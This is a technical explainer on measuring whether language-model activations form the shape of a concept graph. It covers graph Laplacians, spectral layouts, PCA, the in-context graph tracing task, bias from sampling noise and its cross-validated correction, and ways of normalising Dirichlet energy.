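# Testing whether neural representations are shaped like a graph: Dirichlet energy, eigenvector overlap and distance comparison

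## What it means for activations to be shaped like a graph

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. To work out what activations encode, interpretability researchers often take a set of related concepts and look at how the network arranges them relative to one another. In a standard example, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models lay out the seven days of the week in a circle. If each day is linked to the day before and the day after, the circle is a drawing of a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs of them. Researchers have since made similar claims about grids, lines and honeycomb lattices, and about words that are unrelated until a prompt gives them neighbours.

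A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B (Meta, 2024), each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the current token and the tokens before it, then adds that update to the current token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because each part of the model only adds to the stream, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) could trace which part supplied which information in a small two-layer model. Reading the stream after a given layer gives one vector per token, and each vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The "shape" of a set of activations is the pattern of distances and directions between these points.

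To test whether activations are shaped like a graph, a researcher first writes down a concept graph. Its nodes are the concepts, and its edges join concepts that are neighbours under the hypothesis, such as Monday and Tuesday. The researcher then represents each concept with one activation vector, called the node vector, which is usually the mean over many occurrences of the word at one layer. The test is whether the arrangement of these vectors fits the graph.

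Graph-shaped activations are interesting partly because they bear on a larger dispute over whether a model that only learns to predict the next token also builds a "world model", an internal model of the process that generated its data. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) makes this connection.

### The Laplacian of a ring and a grid

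Two graphs with 16 nodes each, a ring and a 4×4 grid, illustrate the mathematics. The ring has 16 edges. The grid has 24, which connect horizontal and vertical neighbours but not diagonal ones. A node's degree is its number of neighbours. Every node on the ring has degree 2. On the grid, the corners have degree 2, the other nodes along the sides have degree 3, and the four inner nodes have degree 4.

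The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges. It is a 16×16 table with a 1 where two nodes are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. The degree matrix $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The graph Laplacian is the difference, $L = D - A$. For a path of four nodes in a line, which is a single row of the grid, it looks like this:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

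Suppose that $x$ assigns one number to each node. Multiplying by $L$ gives, at each node, the degree times the node's own value minus the sum of its neighbours' values, so the result is large where a node differs a lot from its neighbours. The identity that makes the Laplacian useful is

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{(i,j) \in E} (x_i - x_j)^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. Spielman (2004), in *Spectral Graph Theory and its Applications*, gets it almost for free by building the matrix one edge at a time: the Laplacian of a single edge gives one squared difference, and the Laplacian of the whole graph is the sum over its edges.

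An eigenvector of $L$ is a list $x$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $Lx = \lambda x$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $x$ is scaled so that the squares of its entries sum to 1, the left side of the identity equals $\lambda$, so the eigenvalue is the total squared change across the edges. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little between neighbours, and those with large eigenvalues change a lot.

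The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and it belongs to the list that gives every node the same value. In a connected graph nothing else has eigenvalue 0, because a total change of zero means the values are equal across every edge and so across the whole graph. A graph in several separate pieces has one zero eigenvalue per piece, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes, and their eigenvectors only show which piece a node belongs to. The informative patterns begin with the smallest eigenvalues above zero, and "low eigenvectors" are the eigenvectors with those eigenvalues.

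On the ring, the eigenvectors are waves. Number the nodes $u = 1, \dots, 16$ and try $x(u) = \cos(\theta u)$, with $\theta = 2\pi k/16$ so that the wave closes up after $k$ full cycles. Then

$$2\cos(\theta u) - \cos(\theta (u-1)) - \cos(\theta (u+1)) = (2 - 2\cos\theta)\cos(\theta u),$$

so the eigenvalue is $2 - 2\cos(2\pi k/16)$. The sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue. One cycle around the ring gives 0.152, which therefore occurs twice. Two cycles give 0.586. At the other extreme, a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 changes by 2 on each of the 16 edges, and its eigenvalue is 4.

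The grid is a product of two four-node paths, so its eigenvalues and eigenvectors can be computed from the path's. Spielman proves that the eigenvalues of a product graph are all the sums of one eigenvalue from each smaller graph, and that its eigenvectors are the products of the corresponding eigenvectors. The four-node path has eigenvalues 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The eigenvector for 0.586 is its slowest-varying non-constant pattern, proportional to 0.924, 0.383, −0.383, −0.924, which decreases steadily from one end to the other. The grid's smallest non-zero eigenvalue is therefore 0.586 + 0, and it occurs twice, once for the pattern that decreases from left to right and once for the pattern that decreases from top to bottom. The next eigenvalue is 1.172, for the product of those two patterns, and the largest is 6.828.

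The ring's minimum of 0.152 is much smaller than the grid's 0.586 because a wave on the ring can spread its rise and fall over 16 steps, while a pattern that falls from one side of the grid to the other has only three. Because the minimum differs between graphs, the same raw amount of variation across edges can be near the minimum on one graph and impossible on another.

### Drawing a graph from its eigenvectors

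Suppose the Laplacian's eigenvectors are numbered from the smallest eigenvalue up. The spectral layout uses entry $i$ of the second eigenvector as node $i$'s horizontal position and entry $i$ of the third as its vertical position. This works because a good drawing keeps neighbours close, and the Laplacian measures exactly the sum of squared edge lengths in a drawing. The constant eigenvector would make that sum zero, but only by placing every node at the same point. If we exclude it and fix the drawing's spread along each axis, the next two eigenvectors give the smallest possible sum.

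For the ring, the coordinates are a cosine and a sine, so the 16 nodes are equally spaced on a circle. For the grid, each node's position depends on its column and row, so the four columns and four rows reappear, with slightly uneven spacing. The gaps between successive columns are in the ratio 0.541 to 0.765 to 0.541, which makes the middle gap about 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the two eigenvectors is equally valid, so the grid may appear rotated, for example with a corner at the bottom.

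This method also works for some other grids. The MMIDS textbook's *Spectral properties of the Laplacian matrix* uses it to redraw a 4×7 grid and gets something very close to the usual picture. The method would fail on a 4×9 grid, because the two slowest patterns both run along the long side. Their eigenvalues (0.121 for half a wave, 0.468 for a full one) are below the 0.586 of the slowest pattern along the short side, so the four nodes in each column land on one point and the drawing is a bent line. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania warn more generally that distinct nodes can share a position.

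### Principal component analysis

Activations with 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers plot them using principal component analysis (PCA). The input here is the set of node vectors, which is 16 points for the 4×4 grid. PCA subtracts their mean, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Sixteen centred points span at most 15 such directions. A PCA plot shows each node's position along two of them, normally the top two.

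Each principal component therefore gives one number per node, as a Laplacian eigenvector does, so the two can be compared directly. PCA uses only the vectors, not the graph. If the PCA plot still resembles the spectral layout, the directions in which the activations vary most across the nodes are also directions in which they change little between connected nodes.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a sharper version in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. If node vectors must keep a certain minimum spread in several directions, with a different minimum for each, and they minimise the total squared distance across edges under that constraint, then their leading principal components are exactly the low eigenvectors. They do not prove the converse, so a plot of principal components that match the low eigenvectors does not establish that anything in the network was minimising that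 total.

### The graph tracing task

Most of the evidence on graph-shaped activations comes from in-context graph tracing, a task that Park and colleagues introduced in the same paper. They placed 16 common, unrelated words (such as apple, bird, milk and sand) at random on a 4×4 grid and took a random walk over it, moving to a horizontal or vertical neighbour at each step. The prompt contained only the sequence of visited words, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", with no description of the grid. The model had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the current word was valid. Park and colleagues scored the predictions by the total probability the model gave to these neighbours.

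The choice of words matters because the network already has vectors for apples and birds, but nothing in ordinary text would arrange them in this particular grid, so if the grid appears in the activations, it came from the prompt.

Park and colleagues ran the same test on a hexagonal lattice with 30 nodes and on rings. Their main ring had 10 nodes, and its prompts were randomly drawn pairs of neighbours rather than a continuous walk. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B. In an earlier, similar task, neuroscientists showed people random walks over a graph of pictures and found signs of the graph's structure in brain scans.

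For the grid plots, Park and colleagues took the residual stream after layer 26, averaged each word's activations over a recent stretch of the prompt, and plotted the 16 averages on the top two principal components. The grid becomes clearer as the context grows from 200 to 400 to 1,400 tokens. The ring also develops across layers. Apple and orange are near each other at layer 6, as expected of two fruits, but by layer 26 they are on opposite sides of the circle, as they are in the prompt's ring. Prediction also improves with context. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, from the ICLR Blogposts, reports a reproduction in which Llama-3.1-8B put about 90% of its probability on valid next words after roughly a thousand tokens.

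Lepori and colleagues found the effect in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2, using grids of 16 and 25 words and straight lines of the same sizes. In some combinations of model and graph, the structure formed early and then degraded as the context grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same task, scoring next-word predictions on 3×3 and 4×4 word grids and reassigning the words in each of 200 trials.

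In the plots, the grid is wider in the centre than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since a random walk visits the inner nodes more often (in the long run, twice as often as the corners). They may well be right, but the bulge alone cannot show that frequency matters, because the exact spectral layout of a 4×4 grid also has a wide middle when every node is counted equally.

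### Why a picture is not enough

A plot shows only two of the 15 directions, and the graph may lie in others. Park and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a ring of weekdays in scrambled order. The top two components still showed the calendar ring, and the ring from the prompt appeared in the third and fourth. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, a ring of unrelated words appeared in components two and three. The usual plot of the top two components would not have shown the prompt's ring in either case.

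Looking at more components and layers brings the opposite problem, because the expected shape can turn up by chance. Fifteen components make 105 possible pairs, which over 32 layers gives 3,360 possible plots of one small set of words. Researchers have to choose among them. For the other models, Park and colleagues plotted grids from the last layer but rings from layers 14, 10, 16 and 20. A perfect ring is unlikely to appear by chance, but a loose ring with two or three nodes out of place is much more likely to. Published plots also often draw in the hypothesised edges, which makes the expected shape easier to see. A plot gives no number to compare across layers, prompts or rival graphs, and it doesn't show where a shape came from. The reproduction in ICLR Blogposts produced a clear grid from random vectors just by adding to each vector the average of its neighbours.

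Researchers therefore commonly use three scores. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the node vectors of neighbouring concepts, so it is low when neighbours lie close together. Park and colleagues tracked it as the context grew. Subspace overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the main directions of variation among the node vectors match the graph's low eigenvectors. Park and colleagues reported a simpler relative of it, the cosine between single components and single eigenvectors. Distance-matrix correlation is the correlation, across every pair of concepts, between their distance in the activations and their distance in the graph.

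The scores can disagree because "shaped like a graph" covers several different claims. Suppose a network placed the node vectors of the 16-node ring evenly along an arc that stops just short of closing. Fifteen of the 16 edges would be short and the last only a little longer, so the gap would barely change the energy. If the arc were straightened into a line, fifteen edges would still be short, but nodes 1 and 16, which are neighbours on the ring, would be the farthest apart of all, and the correlation of distances would be much lower. How much each score changes depends on how the researcher normalises it and on how they first reduced thousands of activations to 16 vectors.

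## Reducing activations to one vector per concept

A 1,400-token walk on the 4×4 grid produces 1,400 activation vectors at every layer, but each of the three scores takes only 16, one per word. To reduce them, researchers choose a layer, a set of token positions and a number of prompts, then average the vectors for each word. Some also centre the averages. These choices can change a score even when the underlying geometry stays the same, mostly because averaging over few occurrences makes distances look larger than they are.

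### Choosing the layer

The prompt's graph shows most clearly in late layers, so Park and colleagues used layer 26 for the grid and layer 21 for the scrambled weekdays. Lepori and colleagues plotted their scores for what they call an arbitrary late layer of Gemma 3. If a researcher tries all 32 layers and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck, as it does when choosing among plots.

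The same problem affects context length. For each model and graph, Lepori and colleagues picked the length that maximised the distance correlation, averaged over the last and third-to-last layers. The chosen lengths ranged from 100 to 1,600, all multiples of 50. This was reasonable because they wanted to know whether a model could use a geometry that was clearly present, but the correlation at the chosen length overstates what new prompts would give. Choosing the layer and length on some word assignments and reporting the score on others avoids this.

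*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes a method that avoids picking a layer by joining the averaged activations from all layers into one long vector. This is a drawback for a graph test because the squared distance between two joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances at each layer, so the layers with the largest activations dominate.

### Choosing the positions and the window

A word that splits into several tokens has several vectors to choose from, so experimenters use words that don't split. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* starts with 250 nouns, keeps those that form a single token when preceded by a space, and uses the 64 with the lowest token IDs as its frequent words.

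Because the vectors change as the context grows, researchers average over a window of recent positions instead of the whole prompt. Park and colleagues use the last 50 tokens, or every token if the context is shorter. Lepori and colleagues slide a 50-token window along the walk. For lines, their prompts consist of random neighbouring pairs, and the window holds 50 pairs. The reproduction in ICLR Blogposts uses the last 200 positions of a 1,400-token walk. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) develop a mathematical theory of how the geometry forms and plot the grid using positions 2,360 to 2,560.

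A longer window gives more occurrences of each word, but it averages together vectors from different stages of the context. A window covering tokens 400 to 1,400 would average over most of the period in which Park and colleagues saw the grid become clearer. Comparisons also need the same rule for selecting positions in every condition. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* fixes this rule before fitting anything, so that inconsistent positions or window lengths cannot create a difference by themselves.

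### Choosing the number of prompts

A random walk visits each node in proportion to its degree in the long run. The degrees of the 4×4 grid sum to 48, so a corner accounts for 2/48 of the tokens, another node along the side for 3/48, and an inner node for 4/48. The expected number of visits is therefore small in a short window:

| Node | One 50-token window | One 200-token window | 16 pooled 50-token windows |
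|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 2.1 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| Other side node | 3.1 | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| Inner node | 4.2 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

Actual counts vary a lot around these averages because a walk tends to stay in one region for a while. Any given corner is missing from about a quarter of 50-token windows, so a typical window lacks one of the four corners and gives no node vector for it.

Park and colleagues deal with this by running a batch of prompts, one starting at each node, which they say ensures that each word appears at least once in the context. Once the context is longer than 50 tokens, though, the starting word has left the window, so the choice of starting nodes no longer guarantees that each word appears in a window. The pooled windows still almost certainly contain every word, because the chance that a corner is missing from all 16 is negligible.

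Pooling by word requires every prompt to put each word at the same grid node. If "apple" is a corner in one prompt and an inner node in another, its average mixes two nodes. Different word assignments are still useful for repeating the whole experiment. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* does this in its accuracy tests, where each trial has its own word assignment and one walk per starting node. The same design would suit node vectors, since each word's activations could be averaged over the walks within a trial, and comparing trials would show how much the score depends on the choice of words.

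### Centring

Centring subtracts the average of the 16 node vectors from each of them. This doesn't change the distances between nodes, so the raw Dirichlet energy and the distance-matrix correlation stay the same. It does affect subspace overlap, because node vectors usually share a large component that has the same value at every node and so matches the constant eigenvector. Yang and colleagues say they start their comparison at the second eigenvector because PCA's centring has already removed the constant pattern.

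The subtracted average should weight all 16 nodes equally. An average over all tokens weights an inner word twice as heavily as a corner word, so subtracting it leaves part of the shared component in the vectors.

Park and colleagues also tried standardising the vectors, which means subtracting their mean and then dividing by their standard deviation. They wanted to rule out the trivial case where the energy is zero because every word has the same vector. The energy curves kept their general shape but became noisier, especially for rings. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the differences between vectors, so the extra noise must come from the division.

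### Why few occurrences make distances too large

Let $\mu_i$ be the vector that word $i$ would have if we could average over unlimited occurrences, and let $\bar{x}_i$ be the average over the $m_i$ occurrences we have. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of one occurrence, i.e. its expected squared distance from $\mu_i$, summed over all 4,096 dimensions. If occurrences are independent, the error in $\bar{x}_i$ has expected squared length $\sigma^2/m_i$, and

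$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar{x}_i - \bar{x}_j\|^2 = \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 + \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m_i} + \frac{1}{m_j}\right).$$

The errors can point in any direction, so their products with the true difference average to zero. Their squares are never negative, so they do not cancel. *Representational models*, which covers methods for comparing patterns of brain activity, gives the same explanation for why distances computed from noisy data come out too large.

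In one 50-token window, the added term is 0.80σ² between a corner and its neighbour on the side, and 0.48σ² between two adjacent inner nodes. Over the grid's 24 edges, it adds 15.4σ² to the Dirichlet energy. The pooled batch has 16 times as many tokens, which reduces this to 0.96σ². That may still be large, because σ² is summed over thousands of dimensions and can exceed the true squared distance between two words even when each dimension is only slightly noisy.

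Occurrences from one walk are also not fully independent, so the effective number is probably lower than the count and the bias somewhat larger.

Unequal visits also create false structure. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, warn of this in neuroscience, where some experimental conditions have noisier measurements than others. Suppose all 16 words on the grid had exactly the same true vector. Every measured distance would then be noise, but opposite corners would have an expected squared distance of 0.96σ², against an average of 0.64σ² for neighbours. Over all 120 pairs, the expected squared distances would correlate with the distances on the grid at about 0.43. Pooling more prompts shrinks these false distances relative to any real ones but does not change their pattern. A ring doesn't have this problem, because its nodes all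 receive the same number of visits in the long run, so the bias is the same for every pair.

The formula also shows how measured distances can shrink while the true means stay fixed. Take two side nodes whose true squared distance equals σ². Their measured squared distance is on average 1.64σ² from one window and 1.04σ² from the pooled batch, a fall of 37% due entirely to having more data. In Park and colleagues' set-up, the number of occurrences grows over the first 50 tokens of context, so the larger sample alone causes part of any early fall in energy. After that the window has a fixed length, but σ² may change. Yang and colleagues' theory implies that a word's activations gather more tightly around one vector as the context grows, which would lower the measured energy even if the 16 true means never moved.

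This bias complicates one of Lepori and colleagues' comparisons. After the walk, their prompts gave the model a few worked examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two steps below it. Normalised energy was higher for words in these examples than for the same words in the walk's last window, and they concluded that the model was not carrying the geometry over. But with the two-step rule on the 4×4 grid, each word in the six examples occurs only once, compared with an average of two to four times in the walk's window. Normalising doesn't remove the bias, because noise adds to the distances between neighbours and between non-neighbours alike, which brings their ratio closer to one. Some of the rise would appear even if the model had kept the geometry perfectly. I expect there is also a real effect, given how poorly the models did on the task, but the energy ratio overstates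 it by an unknown amount.

### Computing distances across independent halves

Neuroscientists have a standard correction, the cross-validated distance. They divide the data into two independent parts, $A$ and $B$, compute the difference between two conditions in each part, and multiply the two differences together:

$$\hat{d}^{\,2}_{ij} = (\bar{x}^A_i - \bar{x}^A_j) \cdot (\bar{x}^B_i - \bar{x}^B_j).$$

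Each factor is the true difference plus an error. The errors come from separate data, so their product averages to zero, and the expected value of the estimate is $\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2$. When two words have the same true vector, the estimate falls above and below zero equally often. Summing the estimates over the edges gives an unbiased estimate of the Dirichlet energy, $\mathrm{tr}(X_A^\top L X_B)$, where the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the node vectors from each half.

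A negative estimate is therefore valid, and rounding it up to zero would bring back some of the bias. Because negative numbers have no real square root, it is simplest to run the distance-matrix correlation on squared distances. The estimate also varies more from sample to sample than the ordinary distance, though Schütt and colleagues note that more repetitions reduce this extra variance.

The halves must be independent. In a brain-imaging experiment on finger sequences, *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses* splits the data by scanning run, on the grounds that noise in different runs is independent. The equivalent for a language model is to split by prompt. Splitting one walk into odd and even positions fails on the grid, because the walk alternates between two sets of cells, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, so each word occurs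 only at odd positions or only at even positions within a walk. With 16 prompts, two groups of eight give about 17 corner visits per group. The data can also be split into more groups, as in *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, which splits its trials into five parts and averages over the pairs of parts.

Neuroscientists usually also reweight the measurement channels by the inverse of the noise covariance, a matrix that describes how noise in different channels varies together. This is harder to justify here because a batch of 800 activations can't determine a 4,096×4,096 covariance matrix without strong assumptions, and the reweighted distance is no longer the distance in the model's own activation space. The unweighted version above already removes the bias.

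*Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, a study of people using brain–machine interfaces, applies the correction to changes in neural activity over time. It measures speed as the distance between neural activity at successive moments, and noise increases this distance even when the activity is moving no faster. A curve of energy against context length needs the same correction if the number or spread of occurrences changes with context length.

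### What the mean hides

In the reproduction in ICLR Blogposts, a word's activations depended on the word before it, so averaging them discarded more than noise. The reproduction plotted the last 200 activations of a walk individually on the top two principal components of the word means, and each word's activations formed separate clusters according to the previous word. "Math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane", and "math" after "egg" between those for "math" and "egg". The post attributes this to parts of the model that copy information from the previous token. The mean for "math" lies among these clusters, possibly where there are no individual activations.

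In Yang and colleagues' theory, the distance between an occurrence at position $k$ and its word's single limiting vector is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$. Clusters that are still distinct after more than 1,200 tokens suggest that the limit is a poor description at these lengths. The likely cause is the theory's assumption about attention, the operation by which a model copies information between positions. It assumes that attention to neighbouring words spreads over all their earlier occurrences in proportion to frequency, but a component that copies the previous token attends to only one occurrence. Yang and colleagues checked their assumptions on Llama-3.1-8B and found that over 72% of attention weight went to the same word, a neighbouring word or the first token. That check can't detect the problem, because in a random walk the previous token is always a neighbour.

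The clusters also make node vectors less reliable when a word has few visits. A corner word has two neighbours, and if a window contains two visits to it, both arrive from the same neighbour half the time. Its node vector then lies in one cluster instead of midway between the two. Averaging within each previous word first, and then across previous words, gives every neighbour equal weight, provided the data include arrivals from all of them. Cross-validated distances do not remove the effect of the previous word, because with enough visits both halves of the data contain the same clusters in similar proportions. Any part of a word's vector that comes from its neighbours still affects the corrected distance and makes neighbouring words closer.

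## Computing and normalising Dirichlet energy

Once every word has a single node vector, Dirichlet energy takes one line of code to compute. Choosing what to divide it by is harder, because the raw energy depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their arrangement.

### From one coordinate to whole vectors

If each node has a single number $x_i$, the energy is $x^\top L x$. On the four-node path, the values 0, 1, 2, 3 differ by 1 across each of the three edges, so their energy is 3. The same four values in the order 0, 2, 1, 3 have energy 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

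A node vector has 4,096 coordinates, and each coordinate is one such list of 16 numbers. The energy of the vectors is the sum of the energies of the coordinates. If $X$ is the 16×4,096 matrix whose rows are the node vectors and $x_f$ is its column $f$, then

$$\mathcal{D}(X) = \sum_{f} x_f^\top L x_f = \mathrm{tr}(X^\top L X) = \sum_{(i,j)\in E} \|x_i - x_j\|^2.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the $f$-th diagonal entry of $X^\top L X$ is $x_f^\top L x_f$. The last step holds because a squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate.

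Published definitions often differ from this by a factor of two. Park and colleagues sum $A_{ij}\|x_i - x_j\|^2$ over all ordered pairs, which counts each edge twice and gives $2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top L X)$, but their appendix equates the same energy with $x^\top L x$, which is half as large. Bison and Sperduti (2025), in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures*, make the same error when they set the trace equal to a sum over every node's neighbours. The error doesn't affect the theorems in either paper or the shape of any curve, but it matters when comparing a published value with a reference value.

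### Normalised energy as an average eigenvalue

The Laplacian can be written as $L = \sum_k \lambda_k u_k u_k^\top$, where $u_k$ are its eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_k$ are their eigenvalues. Substituting this into the trace gives

$$\mathcal{D}(X) = \sum_k \lambda_k \,\|u_k^\top X\|^2.$$

The term $\|u_k^\top X\|^2$ measures how much of the variation among the node vectors follows the pattern $u_k$. If we centre the node vectors, none of it follows the constant pattern. The eigenvectors are at right angles to each other and there are 16 of them, so the other 15 terms add up to the total squared length of the centred vectors, $S = \sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2$. Dividing by $S$ gives the normalised energy

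$$R(X) = \frac{\mathcal{D}(X)}{S} = \sum_{k=2}^{16} \lambda_k\, p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\|u_k^\top X\|^2}{S}.$$

The shares $p_k$ are never negative and sum to 1, so $R$ is an average of the non-zero eigenvalues, weighted by the share of variance on each eigenvector. It therefore lies between 0.152 and 4 on the 16-node ring, and between 0.586 and 6.828 on the 4×4 grid. In the path example, $S$ is 5 for both orders, so $R$ is 0.6 for the values in sequence and 1.8 for the scrambled ones. The lowest possible $R$ on the path is its smallest non-zero eigenvalue, 0.586, so evenly spaced values in sequence are close to the minimum.

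Because the weights multiply eigenvalues, a little variance on the fast-changing patterns counts for a lot. Suppose that on the ring 60% of the variance lies on the one-cycle waves, 20% on the two-cycle waves, and the remaining 20% is spread evenly over the other 11 eigenvectors, whose average eigenvalue is 2.77. Then

$$R = 0.6 \times 0.152 + 0.2 \times 0.586 + 0.2 \times 2.77 = 0.76.$$

The last fifth of the variance contributes nearly three quarters of the score. A PCA plot of these vectors would show a clean ring, but $R$ would be five times its minimum.

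### How raw energy misleads

Most of what researchers know about the weaknesses of Dirichlet energy comes from work on graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and pass information along its edges. In these networks, very low energy is a warning sign of oversmoothing, in which the vectors of different nodes become indistinguishable in the deeper layers. *Position* (2026), a paper in that literature, points out that the energy is zero if and only if all the node vectors are identical. Researchers who study graph tracing treat low energy as a success, so they have to rule out that the vectors have merged.

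Complete merging is easy to detect, but shrinkage is harder because multiplying every vector by $c$ multiplies the energy by $c^2$ without changing the arrangement. For node vectors on the ring with total squared length 1, a perfect circle has energy 0.152 and a random arrangement has about 2.13. Shrinking the random arrangement to a quarter of its size lowers its energy to 0.133, below the perfect circle's.

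Something similar could well happen in a language model. The vectors for "apple" and "plane" start far apart because the words mean different things. If a long walk leads the model to treat all 16 words as interchangeable items in a list, their vectors may move closer together for reasons unrelated to the graph. The energy would then fall for the true graph and for every other graph on the same nodes. The opposite problem arises across layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the vectors often get longer with depth. This raises the energy even if their arrangement keeps the same shape.

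Bison and Sperduti describe a related failure in graph neural networks. If a network's layers smooth the vectors towards one pattern but the researcher's energy is zero only for a different pattern, the energy can fall to zero only because the vectors are shrinking, not because they have lined up.

### Dividing by the total variance

The usual remedy is $R$, a Rayleigh quotient. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) describes it as Dirichlet energy normalised by the magnitude of the vectors. *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) divides by the total squared length so that rescaling all the vectors has no effect.

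Neither of these divisors subtracts the mean first, and for language models that step is essential. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) gives an example with two connected nodes whose values are 10 and 12. Their energy is 4, and the quotient is 4/244, or about 0.016. Dividing both values by ten reduces the energy to 0.04 but leaves the quotient unchanged. The quotient makes the values look extremely smooth only because both are far from zero. After centring, it is 2 for any two different values, because the Laplacian of two connected nodes has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which is 2. The component that all the words' activations share has the same effect as the large mean in this example, so without centring almost any set of activations would look smooth on almost any graph.

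Even with centring, $R$ is undefined when all the node vectors are identical, because both the energy and $S$ are zero. When the vectors are nearly identical, $R$ describes only the pattern of the small differences that remain. Nearly identical vectors can therefore still give a good $R$, so a researcher should report $S$ next to it, ideally as a fraction of the average squared length of the node vectors before centring. Sampling noise also pulls $R$ towards its chance value. Correcting for this by cross-validation requires cross-validating both the energy and its divisor, $S$.

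### Dividing by all pairwise distances

Lepori and colleagues divide the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, whether or not the words are neighbours:

$$R_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{\sum_{i,j}\|x_i - x_j\|^2}.$$

Both sums run over ordered pairs, so the factor of two cancels. For $n$ nodes, the sum of squared distances over unordered pairs equals $nS$, so $R_{\text{pair}} = R/n$. This ratio needs no separate centring, and it is the fraction of the total squared distance that comes from pairs joined by an edge. If distances had nothing to do with the graph, this would on average equal the fraction of pairs that are edges.

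The fraction of pairs that are edges differs between graphs, and so does the chance value. For the four graphs Lepori and colleagues used, the chance values are 0.2 for the 4×4 grid, 0.133 for the 5×5 grid, 0.125 for the 16-word line and 0.08 for the 25-word line. Unorganised vectors on the 25-word line would score lower than a moderately well-organised 4×4 grid. Lepori and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing ratios of energies on the same graph, for example between two ways of formatting the prompt, where the ratio was close to 1. When they test whether the geometry carries over from the walk to the worked examples, they also restrict both sets of vectors to the words that occur in both. This matters because dropping nodes changes the fraction of pairs that are edges.

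A ratio of energies has a ceiling that depends on its starting point. If the walk's vectors score 0.05 on a graph with a chance value of 0.2, vectors with no graph structure at all would give a ratio of 4. If the walk's vectors score 0.15, the same total loss of structure gives only 1.33. The size of the ratio can't be interpreted without the two scores behind it. (Lepori and colleagues' main text also describes the ratio as the walk's energy over the examples' energy, which is upside down given their conclusion that a value above 1 means worse geometry in the examples.)

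### Weighting by degree

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, keep the same numerator but weight each node's contribution to the divisor by its degree $d_i$:

$$R_{\text{deg}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(X^\top L X)}{\sum_i d_i \|x_i - \bar{x}_d\|^2}, \qquad \bar{x}_d = \frac{\sum_i d_i x_i}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

Degree weighting matches the long-run visit counts of a random walk, which also uses every edge equally often. The numerator is then proportional to the average squared distance between the node vectors of consecutive words, and the divisor is proportional to the variance of the node vectors the walk visits. With the constants included, $R_{\text{deg}}$ equals 1 minus the correlation between the node vectors of consecutive words, so it can't exceed 2. A score of 1 means that knowing one word's vector doesn't help predict the next word's, and a score near 0 means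 the vector barely changes from step to step.

On a ring, every node has degree 2, so $R_{\text{deg}}$ is $R/2$. On a grid, the ratio between the two is not fixed, because the divisor of $R_{\text{deg}}$ weights inner nodes twice as much as corners.

Another common form divides each vector by the square root of its node's degree before taking differences, which corresponds to the symmetric normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. Bison and Sperduti prove that this energy isn't generally zero when all the node vectors are identical. On the 4×4 grid, 16 copies of one vector $c$ have an energy of $0.18\,\|c\|^2$, because corners, sides and inner nodes have different degrees. If the activations aren't centred, much of the score could come from the component that all words share. This problem doesn't occur on a ring, where all the degrees are equal.

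Bison and Sperduti still think the normalised form is right for many graph neural networks, because those networks smooth their vectors with the same normalised matrix. A language model that reads a list of words has no graph matrix built into it, so their argument is not a reason to prefer the normalised form here.

### Standardising each dimension

If Park and colleagues standardised each of the 4,096 dimensions separately, their standardised energy is a sum of normalised energies, one per dimension. With $s_f^2$ as the variance of dimension $f$ across the 16 nodes, it is

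$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{std}} = \sum_f \frac{x_f^\top L x_f}{s_f^2} = n \sum_f R_f,$$

where $R_f$ is the normalised energy of dimension $f$ alone. Dividing by $n$ and by the number of dimensions gives the plain average of the $R_f$. The total-variance form $R$ is also an average of the $R_f$, but it weights each dimension by its share of the variance.

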